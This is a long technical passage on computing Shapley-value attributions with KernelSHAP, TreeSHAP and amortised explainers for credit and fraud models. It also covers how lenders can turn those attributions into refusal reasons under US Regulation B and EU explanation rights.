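Anyone can compute the attributions for the two-feature credit model by hand, because there are only four subsets of features. A model with 30 features has 2³⁰ subsets, about 1.07 billion, and with a background of 100 records each value v(S) takes 100 runs of the model. Leaving subsets out is risky, because every v(S) has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula and the model may behave oddly on the skipped subsets. Software therefore either estimates the attributions from a sample or uses the structure of one type of model, usually decision trees, and some of these shortcuts also change the definition of the attributions being computed.

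The simplest method starts from a reference record, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time in a random order, and measures how much the score changes at each switch. With 30 features, one pass takes 31 runs of the model and gives a rough estimate for every feature. The average over many orders and reference records approaches the marginal Shapley values.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, turns the Shapley formula into a regression. It looks for feature shares that, added up over the features in S, come as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅) for every subset S:

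$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{S\neq\varnothing,N} w(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The shares must also add up to v(N) − v(∅). With these weights, the best fit over all subsets is exactly the Shapley value.

In the credit model under the marginal definition, knowing only that utilisation is high raises the refused applicant's expected score by 4.6 points, from 12.9% to 17.5%. Knowing only about the missed payment raises it by 14.1 points. These add up to 18.7 points, but the shares must add up to 27.1. The two subsets have equal weight, so the best fit divides the remaining 8.4 points equally, giving 8.8 points for utilisation and 18.3 for the missed payment.

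With more features the weights differ. For ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. KernelSHAP usually fits the regression to a sample of subsets, which makes the result an estimate. The experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of the 16 features in German credit data.

The regression can also drop features. In the same paper's test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, a setting allowed only ten nonzero attributions per patient, and two runs for the same patient shared only about five of the ten features. KernelSHAP may therefore give a feature a zero because the regression dropped it, even if the model uses it. Credit bureau files can also have hundreds of columns, so lenders should check this setting.

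KernelSHAP works with any model but is slow. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows and 1,024 subsets took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per borrower.

### TreeSHAP with background data

TreeSHAP is much faster because it uses the structure of decision trees. Its two modes, which SHAP software calls "interventional" and "tree path dependent", compute different quantities.

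The interventional mode compares the applicant with one background record at a time. For each leaf of a tree, it finds which features must have the applicant's values, and which the background record's, for a hybrid of the two to reach that leaf. Suppose a features must come from the applicant and b from the background record. If features switch from the background record's values to the applicant's in random order, switching a given feature of the first kind makes the hybrid reach the leaf with probability (a−1)! b!/(a+b)!, so that feature receives that fraction of the leaf's score. Switching a given feature of the second kind makes the hybrid stop reaching the leaf with probability a! (b−1)!/(a+b)!, so that feature loses that fraction of the score.

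For the refused applicant and a reference with neither mark, the four leaves of the credit model contribute these points:

| Leaf | Score | From the applicant | From the reference | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both marks | 40% | both | none | +20 | +20 |
| Missed payment only | 20% | payment record | utilisation | −10 | +10 |
| High utilisation only | 10% | utilisation | payment record | +5 | −5 |
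| Neither mark | 4% | none | both | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | 13 | 23 |

The totals match the fixed-baseline attributions. The algorithm repeats this for every tree and background record and averages the results, which gives the exact marginal values for that background. The order of a tree's splits does not affect these values. Running time grows in proportion to the number of background records, which discourages people from using many.

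Newer algorithms avoid most of that computation. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes one that runs the background records through each tree once and reuses the counts for every explained record. For 5,000 refusals and 10,000 background records, the standard algorithm processes 50 million pairs, while this one processes 15,000 records. Its computation rises steeply with tree depth, so it suits boosted models with fairly shallow trees.

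### TreeSHAP without background data

The path-dependent mode needs no background data, because a trained tree stores how many training records went down each branch. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by those counts.

Suppose a tree reproduces the credit model and splits on the missed payment first and on utilisation second. If only the missed payment is known, the calculation enters the branch for missed payments, where 80% of the training records have high utilisation, so v(D) is 36%. If only utilisation is known, it follows both branches at the first split, 75% to 25%, so v(U) is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%. A tree that splits on utilisation first gives 27.1% for v(U) and 27.0% for v(D). Both trees give every applicant the same score, but the refused applicant's explanation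 changes:

| Method | v(U) | v(D) | High utilisation | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, missed payment first | 17.5% | 36.0% | 4.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Path-dependent, utilisation first | 27.1% | 27.0% | 13.6 points | 13.5 points |
| Marginal, either tree | 17.5% | 27.0% | 8.8 points | 18.3 points |
| Conditional, either tree | 27.1% | 36.0% | 9.1 points | 18.0 points |

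Each tree uses the marginal value for one feature and the conditional value for the other. The path-dependent attributions also equal the causal Shapley values if the first feature in the tree is assumed to cause the second. The training algorithm chose the order of splits to separate good from bad borrowers, so the order is not evidence that one feature causes the other. A forest with equal numbers of the two trees would give 9.0 and 18.1 points, halfway between the marginal and conditional results, but a real ensemble need not be balanced.

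This mode always gives zero to a feature that appears in none of the trees, but it can give credit to a feature that the trees split on even if the model's output never depends on that feature. In the payment-only model, for example, utilisation gets 4.0 points if the tree splits first on utilisation and then on the payment record within each branch.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023), which came from work at the card issuer Discover, demonstrates this effect by writing the same function of two features as two different trees. For 27% of the records, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features in opposite orders for the two trees, giving them −0.49 and −0.25 with one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 with the other. The marginal values are −0.40 and −0.35 with both. The first splits of the two trees separate the training data almost equally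 well, so a small change in the data could determine which tree a lender gets.

Filom and colleagues chose the numbers in this example to produce the reversal, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in production models. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues prove that the path-dependent values need not converge to the marginal ones as the number of records grows. The credit example already uses exact population shares, and its attributions still depend on the tree. If the features are independent, the path-dependent and marginal values agree.

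SHAP can check that the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output, but this common check cannot show which definition the software used. All four rows of the table above pass because they have the same starting value (12.9%) and the same total (27.1 points).

### Explanations within milliseconds

Sampling methods are too slow for a payment firm that must release or hold a transaction within milliseconds. Filom and colleagues describe an exact alternative for CatBoost, a boosting library whose trees are symmetric, meaning that every branch at the same level splits on the same feature and threshold. The only population data needed to compute such a tree's marginal values are its leaf counts, and the values are the same for every record in a leaf, so they can be computed in advance and stored in a table. Explaining a transaction then means finding its leaf in each tree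 and adding up the stored values. For the credit model, the table has four rows, and the refused applicant's row contains 8.8 and 18.3.

Both credit trees are symmetric in this sense, so their stored counts would have been enough to compute the marginal values. The path-dependent mode gives different values because it combines the same counts differently.

For other models, an amortised explainer moves the computation to a training stage. It is a neural network that predicts all of a record's attributions in one pass. FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) trains this network with KernelSHAP's regression. It repeatedly draws a record and a subset S of features, compares the sum of the subset's predicted attributions with v(S), and adjusts the network to reduce the error, so it doesn't need precomputed Shapley values for training. If the predicted attributions do not add up to the score difference,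 the method divides the gap equally among the features. For example, predictions of 8 and 18 points for the refused applicant would become 8.55 and 18.55.

The network learns one definition and one background. A fraud team that wants to compare alerts with harmless alerts instead of ordinary traffic has to train another network, and it should also retrain after every update of the fraud model. The network gives the same result each time it runs on the same transaction, even if that result is wrong, so consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured the accuracy of their amortised explainers in their audit.

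A bank's model may use a credit score from an outside bureau as one of its features. KernelSHAP can divide that feature's attribution among the bureau's own inputs only if the bank can run the bureau's model. Chen, Lundberg and Lee propose splitting the attribution in proportion to the bureau's own explanation of its score. Suppose the bank attributes 12 points of risk to the bureau's score, and the bureau attributes three quarters of the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score to late payments and the rest to the age of the accounts. Late payments then receive 9 points and account age 3. Neither firm has to reveal its model, but both must compare the applicant with the same reference records, and the split only approximates the Shapley values of the combined model.

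### What the packages do by default

According to SHAP's documentation, the default setting for tree models since version 0.47 is "auto". With this setting, `shap.TreeExplainer(model, data)` uses the interventional mode and `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` uses the path-dependent one. Two analysts at the same lender could therefore explain the same refusal under different definitions without choosing to. A user can set the mode explicitly, but requesting "interventional" without supplying data does not yet cause an error, although the developers plan to add one. For XGBoost classifiers, only the interventional mode can explain probabilities instead of log-odds.

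| Software | What the user supplies | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's tree explainer | model and background data | marginal |
| SHAP's tree explainer | model only | path-dependent |
| SHAP's kernel explainer | model and background data | marginal |
| Attributions built into XGBoost and LightGBM | model only | path-dependent |
| shapiq's tree explainer | model only | path-dependent |
| shapr | model, training data and a named estimation method | conditional, unless the method assumes independence |

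The row for XGBoost and LightGBM follows Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues. According to its documentation, shapiq, a Python package that also computes interactions between features, uses the path-dependent mode by default.

The "approximate" option in SHAP's tree explainer does not produce Shapley values. It follows the applicant's path down each tree and credits the feature used at each split with the resulting change in the average score. With the tree that splits on the missed payment first, the refused applicant would get 23.1 points for the missed payment and 4.0 for utilisation. With the other tree, the missed payment would get 12.9 and utilisation 14.2.

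SHAP may not use all of a large background dataset. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues found that the interventional mode uses at most 100 background rows, although SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. Since version 0.52.0, of May 2026, SHAP has logged a message when it reduces the background, according to its *Release notes* (2026), but at the "info" level, which Python does not display by default. A lender that supplies 10,000 applicants as the background should check how many rows the explainer kept.

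### Sampling error

In interventional mode, TreeSHAP is exact only for the background rows it used, although the documentation calls it exact. A different random draw of rows gives different attributions. Merrick and Taly measure this sampling error with a confidence interval derived from single-reference attributions. For the refused applicant, a background of 100 random applicants would give 8.8 ± 1.3 points for high utilisation and 18.3 ± 2.1 for the missed payment.

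To rank the reasons, it is better to compute an interval for the difference between two attributions, because both use the same references and so their errors are correlated. Here the difference is 9.5 ± 2.2 points, so 100 references are enough to determine the order.

The bicycle model needed far more references. With 100, the interval for the hour of day's attribution was −36 to 15 rentals, which implies that the attributions against single references had a standard deviation of about 130. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to a tenth of that width, which takes about a hundred times as many references because the width shrinks with the square root of their number. The official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 references, so an analyst who followed the warning could easily have reported the wrong sign for the attribution.

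When the calculation also samples orders of features, Merrick and Taly draw a new order with each reference. The spread of the results then reflects both sources of error, and the same formula gives the interval. The estimator must be unbiased, and the orders must be drawn independently of the references.

### When repeated runs give different reasons

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a January 2026 study by Hwang, Lee and colleagues, measured how often such errors change the reported reasons. They used German Credit (988 loans, 16 features), Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers, 10 features), and two data sets on income and diabetes. They trained five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. For each model, they explained the same test records five times with KernelSHAP, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared every pair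 of runs.

With FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, two runs disagreed on the leading feature in 42.9% of comparisons, and the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature for 67.7% of the 9,000 borrowers. On German Credit, these figures were 4.4% and 8.1%. The 1,024 subsets in each run cover every combination of ten features, so the disagreement on Give Me Some Credit must come almost entirely from the choice of background rows.

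The attributions changed little, and the total distance between two runs practically never exceeded the study's benchmark for random variation. The reasons changed because several features had small attributions of similar size, so a slight shift reordered them. The test also included records that were not refusals. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in Give Me Some Credit became seriously delinquent, so most had little risk to explain. A lender would need to repeat the test on its own refusals to learn how stable the reasons in its letters are.

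Explanations of refusals can be unstable too. The study describes a German applicant to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two of the five runs produced the same top three features. The size of the loan ranked anywhere from first to sixth, with an attribution between 0.018 and 0.088, and no feature appeared in the top three in more than three runs. This was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in these data, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

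Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows cut the share of pairs with different top-three features from 49% to 19% for FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit. Earlier work cited in the paper also found that stability improved between 100 and 1,000 rows. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks when the background contained all 790 training records. KernelSHAP was sampling feature subsets, so more background rows could not remove the remaining noise.

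A compression method that selects representative background rows lowered disagreement on the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. K-means clustering instead replaces the rows with weighted cluster centres, which need not be real applicants, so it computes a different quantity. Its explanations agreed closely from run to run, but not with those based on the full background. With a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the k-means explanations had different top three features from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with 6% for randomly drawn rows.

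Conditional estimates also vary between runs. On the diabetes data, estimates from conditional inference trees with 1,000 draws changed the leading feature in at least one of five runs for 10% to 13% of patients, compared with 14% to 16% for marginal values with 100 background rows. A recent release of shapr changed the default random seed from 1 to none, so repeating the same call may now give slightly different numbers unless the user sets a seed.

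### The record to keep

An auditor who wants to reproduce an explanation needs the model, the applicant's data, the list of features or blocks treated as players, and the settings below. The pairs in the last column are for the refused applicant and list utilisation first.

| Setting | Example | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | marginal, interventional mode | path-dependent: 4.3 and 22.8, or 13.6 and 13.5, instead of 8.8 and 18.3 |
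| Population | all applicants in a given year | booked customers: 10.4 and 24.4 |
| Background size | 1,000 rows | 100 rows: errors of about ±1.3 and ±2.1 |
| Seed | seeds for the background and the subsets | another draw of the same size |
| Output scale | probability | log-odds: 0.64 and 1.34 |
| Software | package and model library versions | changes in defaults and corrected errors |

The SHAP version affects the handling of missing data as well as the default mode. Version 0.47.1 corrected wrong attributions for records with missing data in some scikit-learn tree models. Version 0.52.0 corrected the GPU code so that missing values follow the same branches as in the XGBoost model being explained. Credit files often have gaps, so recomputing an explanation after either correction could give a different result from the one a lender already sent.

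A seed reproduces a draw only if the data are in the same order and the software draws in the same way. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also found that KernelSHAP's seed had no effect on which subsets it sampled. Storing the background rows themselves, along with the starting value and the attributions, is safer than relying on a seed alone. If the average score of the stored rows, on the scale being explained, does not equal the starting value, the explainer used a different background from the one on file.

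## Turning attributions into reasons for a refused applicant

Shapley values are numbers, but a lender must give a refused applicant reasons in words. In the United States, this duty comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the rule with an official interpretation under the title *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

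### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must either give the specific reasons or explain the applicant's right to request them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards.

The bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must relate only to factors the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness seems unclear, such as the age of a car. The notice need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

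Because reasons must be factors the model scored, some Shapley definitions, or at least some of their results, are ruled out. A notice based on conditional values could break this rule by listing a feature the model never uses, such as utilisation in the payment-only model. Fixed-baseline, marginal, filtered and counterfactual backgrounds avoid this problem.

Lenders refuse some applicants before a model scores them. If a lender refuses everyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must disclose the bankruptcy. If a lender combines a score with a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score was inconclusive and the officer then refused the loan. A Shapley explanation that treats the whole procedure as one function cannot show which part led to the refusal.

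The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies when the lender used a credit score from a bureau. The lender must disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them. Scoring companies supply these factors as reason codes. Passing them on does not satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the bureau's score and not the lender's decision. An applicant may therefore receive two different lists of reasons.

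### Near-passing applicants and all applicants

The interpretation lets lenders choose how to select reasons and describes two acceptable methods. Both suit a scorecard, which awards points for each factor, with more for safer values. Each method picks the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

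In an additive scorecard, a factor's Shapley attribution equals this shortfall in points. The near-passing method therefore corresponds to a filtered background that keeps only a narrow band of passing scores, and the all-applicants method corresponds to a marginal background. In the two-feature credit model, the refused applicant's log-odds attributions against all applicants are 0.64 for high utilisation and 1.34 for the missed payment. The near-passing applicants all have high utilisation and a clean payment record, so against them the attributions are 0 and 1.79. A notice would list both factors under the all-applicants method but only the missed payment under the near-passing method, and either method is acceptable under the interpretation.

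The correspondence is weaker for models with interactions. A boosted model doesn't assign points to each factor, so Shapley values can be used instead, but Sudjianto and Burakov note that neither the rule nor its interpretation specifically addresses Shapley attributions for groups of fields. In an additive model, marginal and joint-marginal backgrounds both reproduce the all-applicants method, and a record of feature means does too if each factor's contribution is linear in its value. The three backgrounds give different results once features interact, and there is no reason in the regulator's text to prefer one of them.

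The wording also does not fully define the populations. "Slightly above" does not specify how wide the band is. "All applicants" includes the people the lender refused, so using booked customers as the background makes a different comparison.

The all-applicants method can also fail to produce a reason. If a lender accepts only 15% of applications, someone just short of the cutoff may be better than average on every factor, but the lender still has to explain the refusal. This can't happen when the comparison is with near-passing applicants, because the total gap is always positive and so at least one factor must count against the applicant.

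Lenders may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. This makes the industry's points-below-maximum method harder to defend than its long use suggests. Suppose an applicant earns 40 points for length of credit history, where near-passing applicants average 60 and the maximum is 100. The applicant also earns 30 points for utilisation, where the average is 65 and the maximum is 80. Utilisation has the larger shortfall against the near-passing average (35 points versus 20), but credit history has the larger shortfall against the maximum (60 versus 50). The same doubt applies to the very safe reference record in the Wells Fargo study, so a lender that uses such a reference should check how often its leading reasons match those from one of the two named methods.

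### The rule at the end of 2026

The notice requirements still apply, but on 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on applying them to complex models, along with 65 other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). Circular 2022-03 had confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The second circular had added that lenders could not simply tick boxes on the sample checklist of reasons if this failed to inform applicants accurately (CFPB, 2023).

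The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and promised to keep reviewing the documents, but said it would not enforce or rely on them in the meantime. It also announced it would cut its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that other federal regulators and the states share its authority. The circulars were never binding, and the rule itself still requires lenders to give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors scored. A lender with a complex model therefore has the same duty as before, with less official guidance and probably less federal supervision.

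In April 2026 the bureau amended other parts of Regulation B. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule states that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, and the summary lists no changes to adverse action notices. Under the bureau's interpretation, a proxy audit that finds only unequal scores would no longer point to a breach of ECOA.

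Opponents are challenging the changes in court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a separate suit in the District of Columbia.

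State law may require more. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, describes a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, a list that does not depend on any Shapley definition, and let them correct errors.

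### Testing the near-passing comparison

Sudjianto and Burakov's October 2026 paper applies the near-passing method to boosted trees. It computes Shapley values in log-odds against a filtered background of passing applicants, with blocks of fields as the players.

They simulated credit bureau data so that they would know every applicant's true risk. Three hidden traits (financial stress, credit maturity and the search for new credit) generate six blocks of fields: revolving credit, delinquency (overdue accounts), file age (how long the person's accounts have been open), credit seeking, instalment debt and public records. The simulated default rate is 8.7%.

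Each of five runs trained an XGBoost model on 100,000 records, set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals. The passing band covered scores up to 0.3 log-odds below the cutoff, so the odds of default in the band were at least 74% of those at the cutoff. The band held between 2,199 and 2,564 applicants, and each refused applicant was compared with 50 of them.

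The 50 people were chosen in two ways. The score-band policy draws them uniformly from the band. The proximity policy takes those who share a leaf with the applicant in the most trees, so it favours people whom the model treats as similar to the applicant. The table gives the percentage of refusals for which each block had the largest attribution.

| Block | Score-band references | Proximity references |
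|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 57% | 51% |
| Revolving credit | 26% | 33% |
| Credit seeking | 7% | 9% |
| Public records | 6% | 5% |
| File age | 5% | 1% |
| Instalment debt | 0% | 1% |

The overall shares were similar, but the leading block changed for 32% of applicants. For 11% it changed from delinquency to revolving credit, and for 5% it changed the other way. The median rank correlation between an applicant's two sets of attributions was 0.67.

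Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same references, the fitted model and the true risk formula gave the same leading block for 93% of applicants. Models trained with LightGBM and CatBoost, two other boosting libraries, gave the same leading block as the XGBoost model for 94% to 97%. However, only 87% of the XGBoost model's score-band references also passed under the LightGBM model, and about 80% under the CatBoost model. A lender that changes libraries will therefore change its references even if it keeps the same approval rate.

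Sudjianto and Burakov also applied the score-gap method to FICO's home-equity data, with 9,443 usable records and a made-up cutoff that approved half of the applicants. Delinquency ranked first for 39% of refusals, revolving credit for 32% and file age for 20%. The method drew 30 references per applicant from passing bands of only 45 to 76 people, so choosing them by similarity would probably have given much the same references as choosing them uniformly. The data include no real refusals or notices, so they cannot show whether the method reproduces lenders' reasons. The calculation also does not check whether a mix of blocks from two people is plausible.

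### One refusal with two leading reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant who has an account at least 90 days overdue, was last delinquent a month ago, and uses 53% of a revolving credit limit of $30,809. The first five rows of the table compare the applicant with each reference group's averages, and the other rows give the attributions in log-odds.

| | Applicant | Score-band references | Proximity references |
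|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Balance owed ($ thousands) | 16.2 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Credit limit ($ thousands) | 30.8 | 15.9 | 29.5 |
| Accounts 90+ days overdue | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Oldest account (months) | 294 | 81 | 181 |
| Attribution: delinquency | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Attribution: revolving credit | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Attribution: file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Attribution: other three blocks | | −0.44 | +0.01 |
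| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Only 54% of the score-band references have any account 30 or more days overdue, so the applicant's delinquency stands out. Their average utilisation equals the applicant's, so revolving credit gets almost no attribution. All the proximity references have an overdue account, so the delinquency attribution is a third as large. They use much less of their limits than the applicant does, so revolving credit becomes the leading reason.

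This difference would remain even if the notice listed up to four reasons. With the score band as the reference, only delinquency and file age count against the applicant, whereas with the proximity references the notice would list revolving credit and delinquency. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, so it should not be treated as a typical refusal.

They leave open which group is appropriate. The uniform choice follows the official interpretation more closely, because the interpretation refers to the average among near-passing applicants, not among those who resemble the refused person. A lender that prefers proximity references would have to argue that the results are substantially similar, which is difficult if a third of the leading reasons change. But proximity references help explain why the lender accepted other people with overdue accounts,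 which a refused applicant may well ask.

### Reasons for a score gap and evidence of default

An attribution computed against passing applicants explains why the model scored one person worse than those applicants. It doesn't measure how much a fact reveals about whether that person will default. Credit analysts traditionally measure this with weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio of a category's frequency among defaulters to its frequency among non-defaulters. Weight of evidence gives 85% utilisation the same value in a fifteen-year file with no overdue payments as in a two-year file with several.

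Sudjianto and Burakov propose a conditional version that depends on the rest of the record. It compares the log-odds of default with and without block j, when everything else about the applicant is known:

$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})$$

Here logit p is the log-odds of p, and x₋ⱼ is the record without block j. Suppose 10% of people who match the applicant on all other characteristics default, and adding the applicant's revolving credit data raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so this block supplies log 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence.

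In the two-feature credit model, the missed payment supplies 0.58 units of evidence against the refused applicant and high utilisation only 0.17, although high utilisation adds 0.98 to the log-odds in the model's formula. Most people who have missed a payment also have high utilisation, so high utilisation adds little evidence once the missed payment is known. The two figures sum to 0.75, which is half the difference of 1.50 between the applicant's log-odds and those of the average default rate.

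This shortfall is one reason not to use conditional evidence in notices. If two fields recorded the same missed payment, each would add no evidence once the other was known, and the notice would omit the missed payment that caused the refusal. In the simulation, the values for refused applicants summed to 0.74 to 0.88 on average, compared with total evidence of 1.39 to 1.58.

Averaging over the orders in which blocks become known makes their evidence add up to the total, but it also credits each block for information it carries about other blocks. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt's own term from the true risk formula, the mean order-averaged evidence for instalment debt among refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. A lender could not list instalment debt as a reason if the lender's model did not score it.

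Evidence is also hard to estimate. Training a second model to predict the full model's probability from the record without the block worked best, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 log-odds across blocks. For instalment debt, the error was about as large as the variation between applicants that the estimate was supposed to measure. Using outcomes only from booked accounts changes the quantity being estimated, because an earlier approval policy has already screened out many people with bad values. Among refused applicants, this restriction to booked accounts raised the evidence by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for delinquency.

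For the applicant with two possible leading reasons, the true evidence was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so both point towards default, delinquency more strongly. This doesn't make the proximity explanation wrong, because it concerns what separates the applicant from accepted people who also had overdue accounts. A credit analyst judging the loan needs the evidence, but the notice has to explain the score.

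### From attributions to a letter

Lenders should group fields before they compute anything, and the groups they choose limit how specific the letter can be. They should then rank the groups and discard those with zero or negative attributions, which did not count against the applicant. They shouldn't list four reasons if the last ones are trivial. Against the proximity references, for example, credit seeking got 0.02 of a total gap of 1.75, which is too little to be a principal reason. The rule doesn't define how large a principal reason must be, so a lender needs to set its own minimum share and apply it to every applicant.

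Ties matter most at the end of the list. Regulation B does not require lenders to order reasons by weight, so when two blocks with nearly equal attributions both appear, their order hardly matters. If the fourth and fifth are nearly equal, the lender can list both, because the four-reason maximum is only advice. Some ties result only from drawing a small sample of references. Comparing the applicant with everyone in the reference band removes this sampling error, although the lender still has to choose the band. With six blocks and a band of 2,500 people, this takes 160,000 model runs per applicant, which is manageable for a boosted model when the lender has 30 days to reply.

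Choosing the wording of a reason requires another look at the applicant's record. In the detailed case, the applicant's revolving limit is close to the proximity references' average but the balance is twice theirs, so "high utilisation" describes the difference better than "low credit limit". Sudjianto and Burakov caution that the block's attribution alone cannot establish this. A lender could test it by lowering the balance, recalculating utilisation and scoring the new record with the limit unchanged.

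The same case shows how an accurate reason can mislead. File age contributes +0.40 against the score band, although the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old and the references' oldest accounts average under seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that a young file lowers the risk of people with high utilisation, and the model learned this. Under the official interpretation, the lender must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but need not give the direction. A letter that lists "length of credit history" would therefore comply, but most readers would think their history was too short. The lender could avoid this by saying that a long history counted against the applicant. If it would be embarrassed to explain that, its model probably has a problem.

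A lender can test several reference policies on past refusals before adopting one, and count how often the listed reasons change. In the detailed case, delinquency is listed under both policies, while revolving credit and file age are each listed under only one. The lender should fix one policy in advance, because choosing separately for each applicant would let it pick the more convenient reasons. It also needs to repeat the check after recalibrating the model, because recalibration can move people into or out of a band of fixed width.

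### Explanation duties in Europe

European law also requires explanations but names no comparison group. Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's data protection regulation entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A firm that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

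The court suggested that it may be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Running the model again on the changed data shows this without Shapley values. The refused applicant in the credit model would be told that a clean payment record would have led to acceptance, but low utilisation would not.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them and other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so if a fraud model blocks a customer's payment, the customer cannot rely on the credit-scoring entry to claim an explanation.

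## How far the definitions differ on real data and in front of fraud analysts

In the two-feature credit model, the choice of definition can change the leading reason for a refusal. Lenders and fraud teams also need to know how much the definitions differ on real records, and whether the people who read the explanations notice the differences or make better decisions. The broadest evidence comes from the April 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues at Feedzai and the University of Porto. They computed eight kinds of Shapley values under the same conditions and showed them to 37 people in 3,735 case reviews.

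The eight definitions are two fixed-baseline values, one against a record of zeros and one against the mean record, and the uniform, marginal, joint-marginal, conditional, counterfactual and filtered values. The five datasets are German Credit, FICO's home-equity data, a census income dataset, maternal health records, and a private set of card payments with 54 features. The team trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM boosted-tree model on each. They discarded most of the legitimate card payments, which raised the share of fraud to 9.1%, far more than a payment firm normally sees.

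### Five measures that need no readers

Researchers often judge explanations with formulas that compare the attributions with the model's behaviour. Deletion AUC tests whether the features with the largest attributions matter most to the model. One removes features in order of attribution and tracks the model's uncertainty through its entropy H, which is zero for a predicted probability of 0 or 1 and highest at 50%. AUC means the area under the resulting curve and has nothing to do with the AUC that describes how well a model ranks borrowers. With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the record without its top k features,

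$$\text{deletion AUC}=1-\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H(x^{(k)})-H(x)}{H(x^{(d)})-H(x)}$$

A lower deletion AUC is better, because it means that removing the first few features already changes the uncertainty. Suppose we remove a mark from the refused applicant in the credit model by setting it to 0. Removing the missed payment first takes the score from 40% to 10% and then to 4%, which gives a deletion AUC of 0.16. Removing high utilisation first takes the score from 40% to 20% and then to 4%, which gives 0.33. The formula uses only the order of the features, so every definition that puts the missed payment first gets 0.16, however it divides the points.

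The formula does not specify what value a removed feature takes, and the definitions differ on this same question. It also fails when the model is equally certain before and after features are removed. If a fraud alert scores 96% and the record scores 4% after removal, the entropy is the same, so the denominator is zero even though the score has fallen by 92 percentage points.

Insertion AUC reverses the test by restoring features to an empty record, starting with the highest attribution. A higher value is better because adding the most important features first should quickly raise the model's confidence.

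Perturbation sensitivity and counterfactual contrastivity share one ratio. For the explained record x and an altered record x′, it divides the change in the attributions φ by the change in the score:

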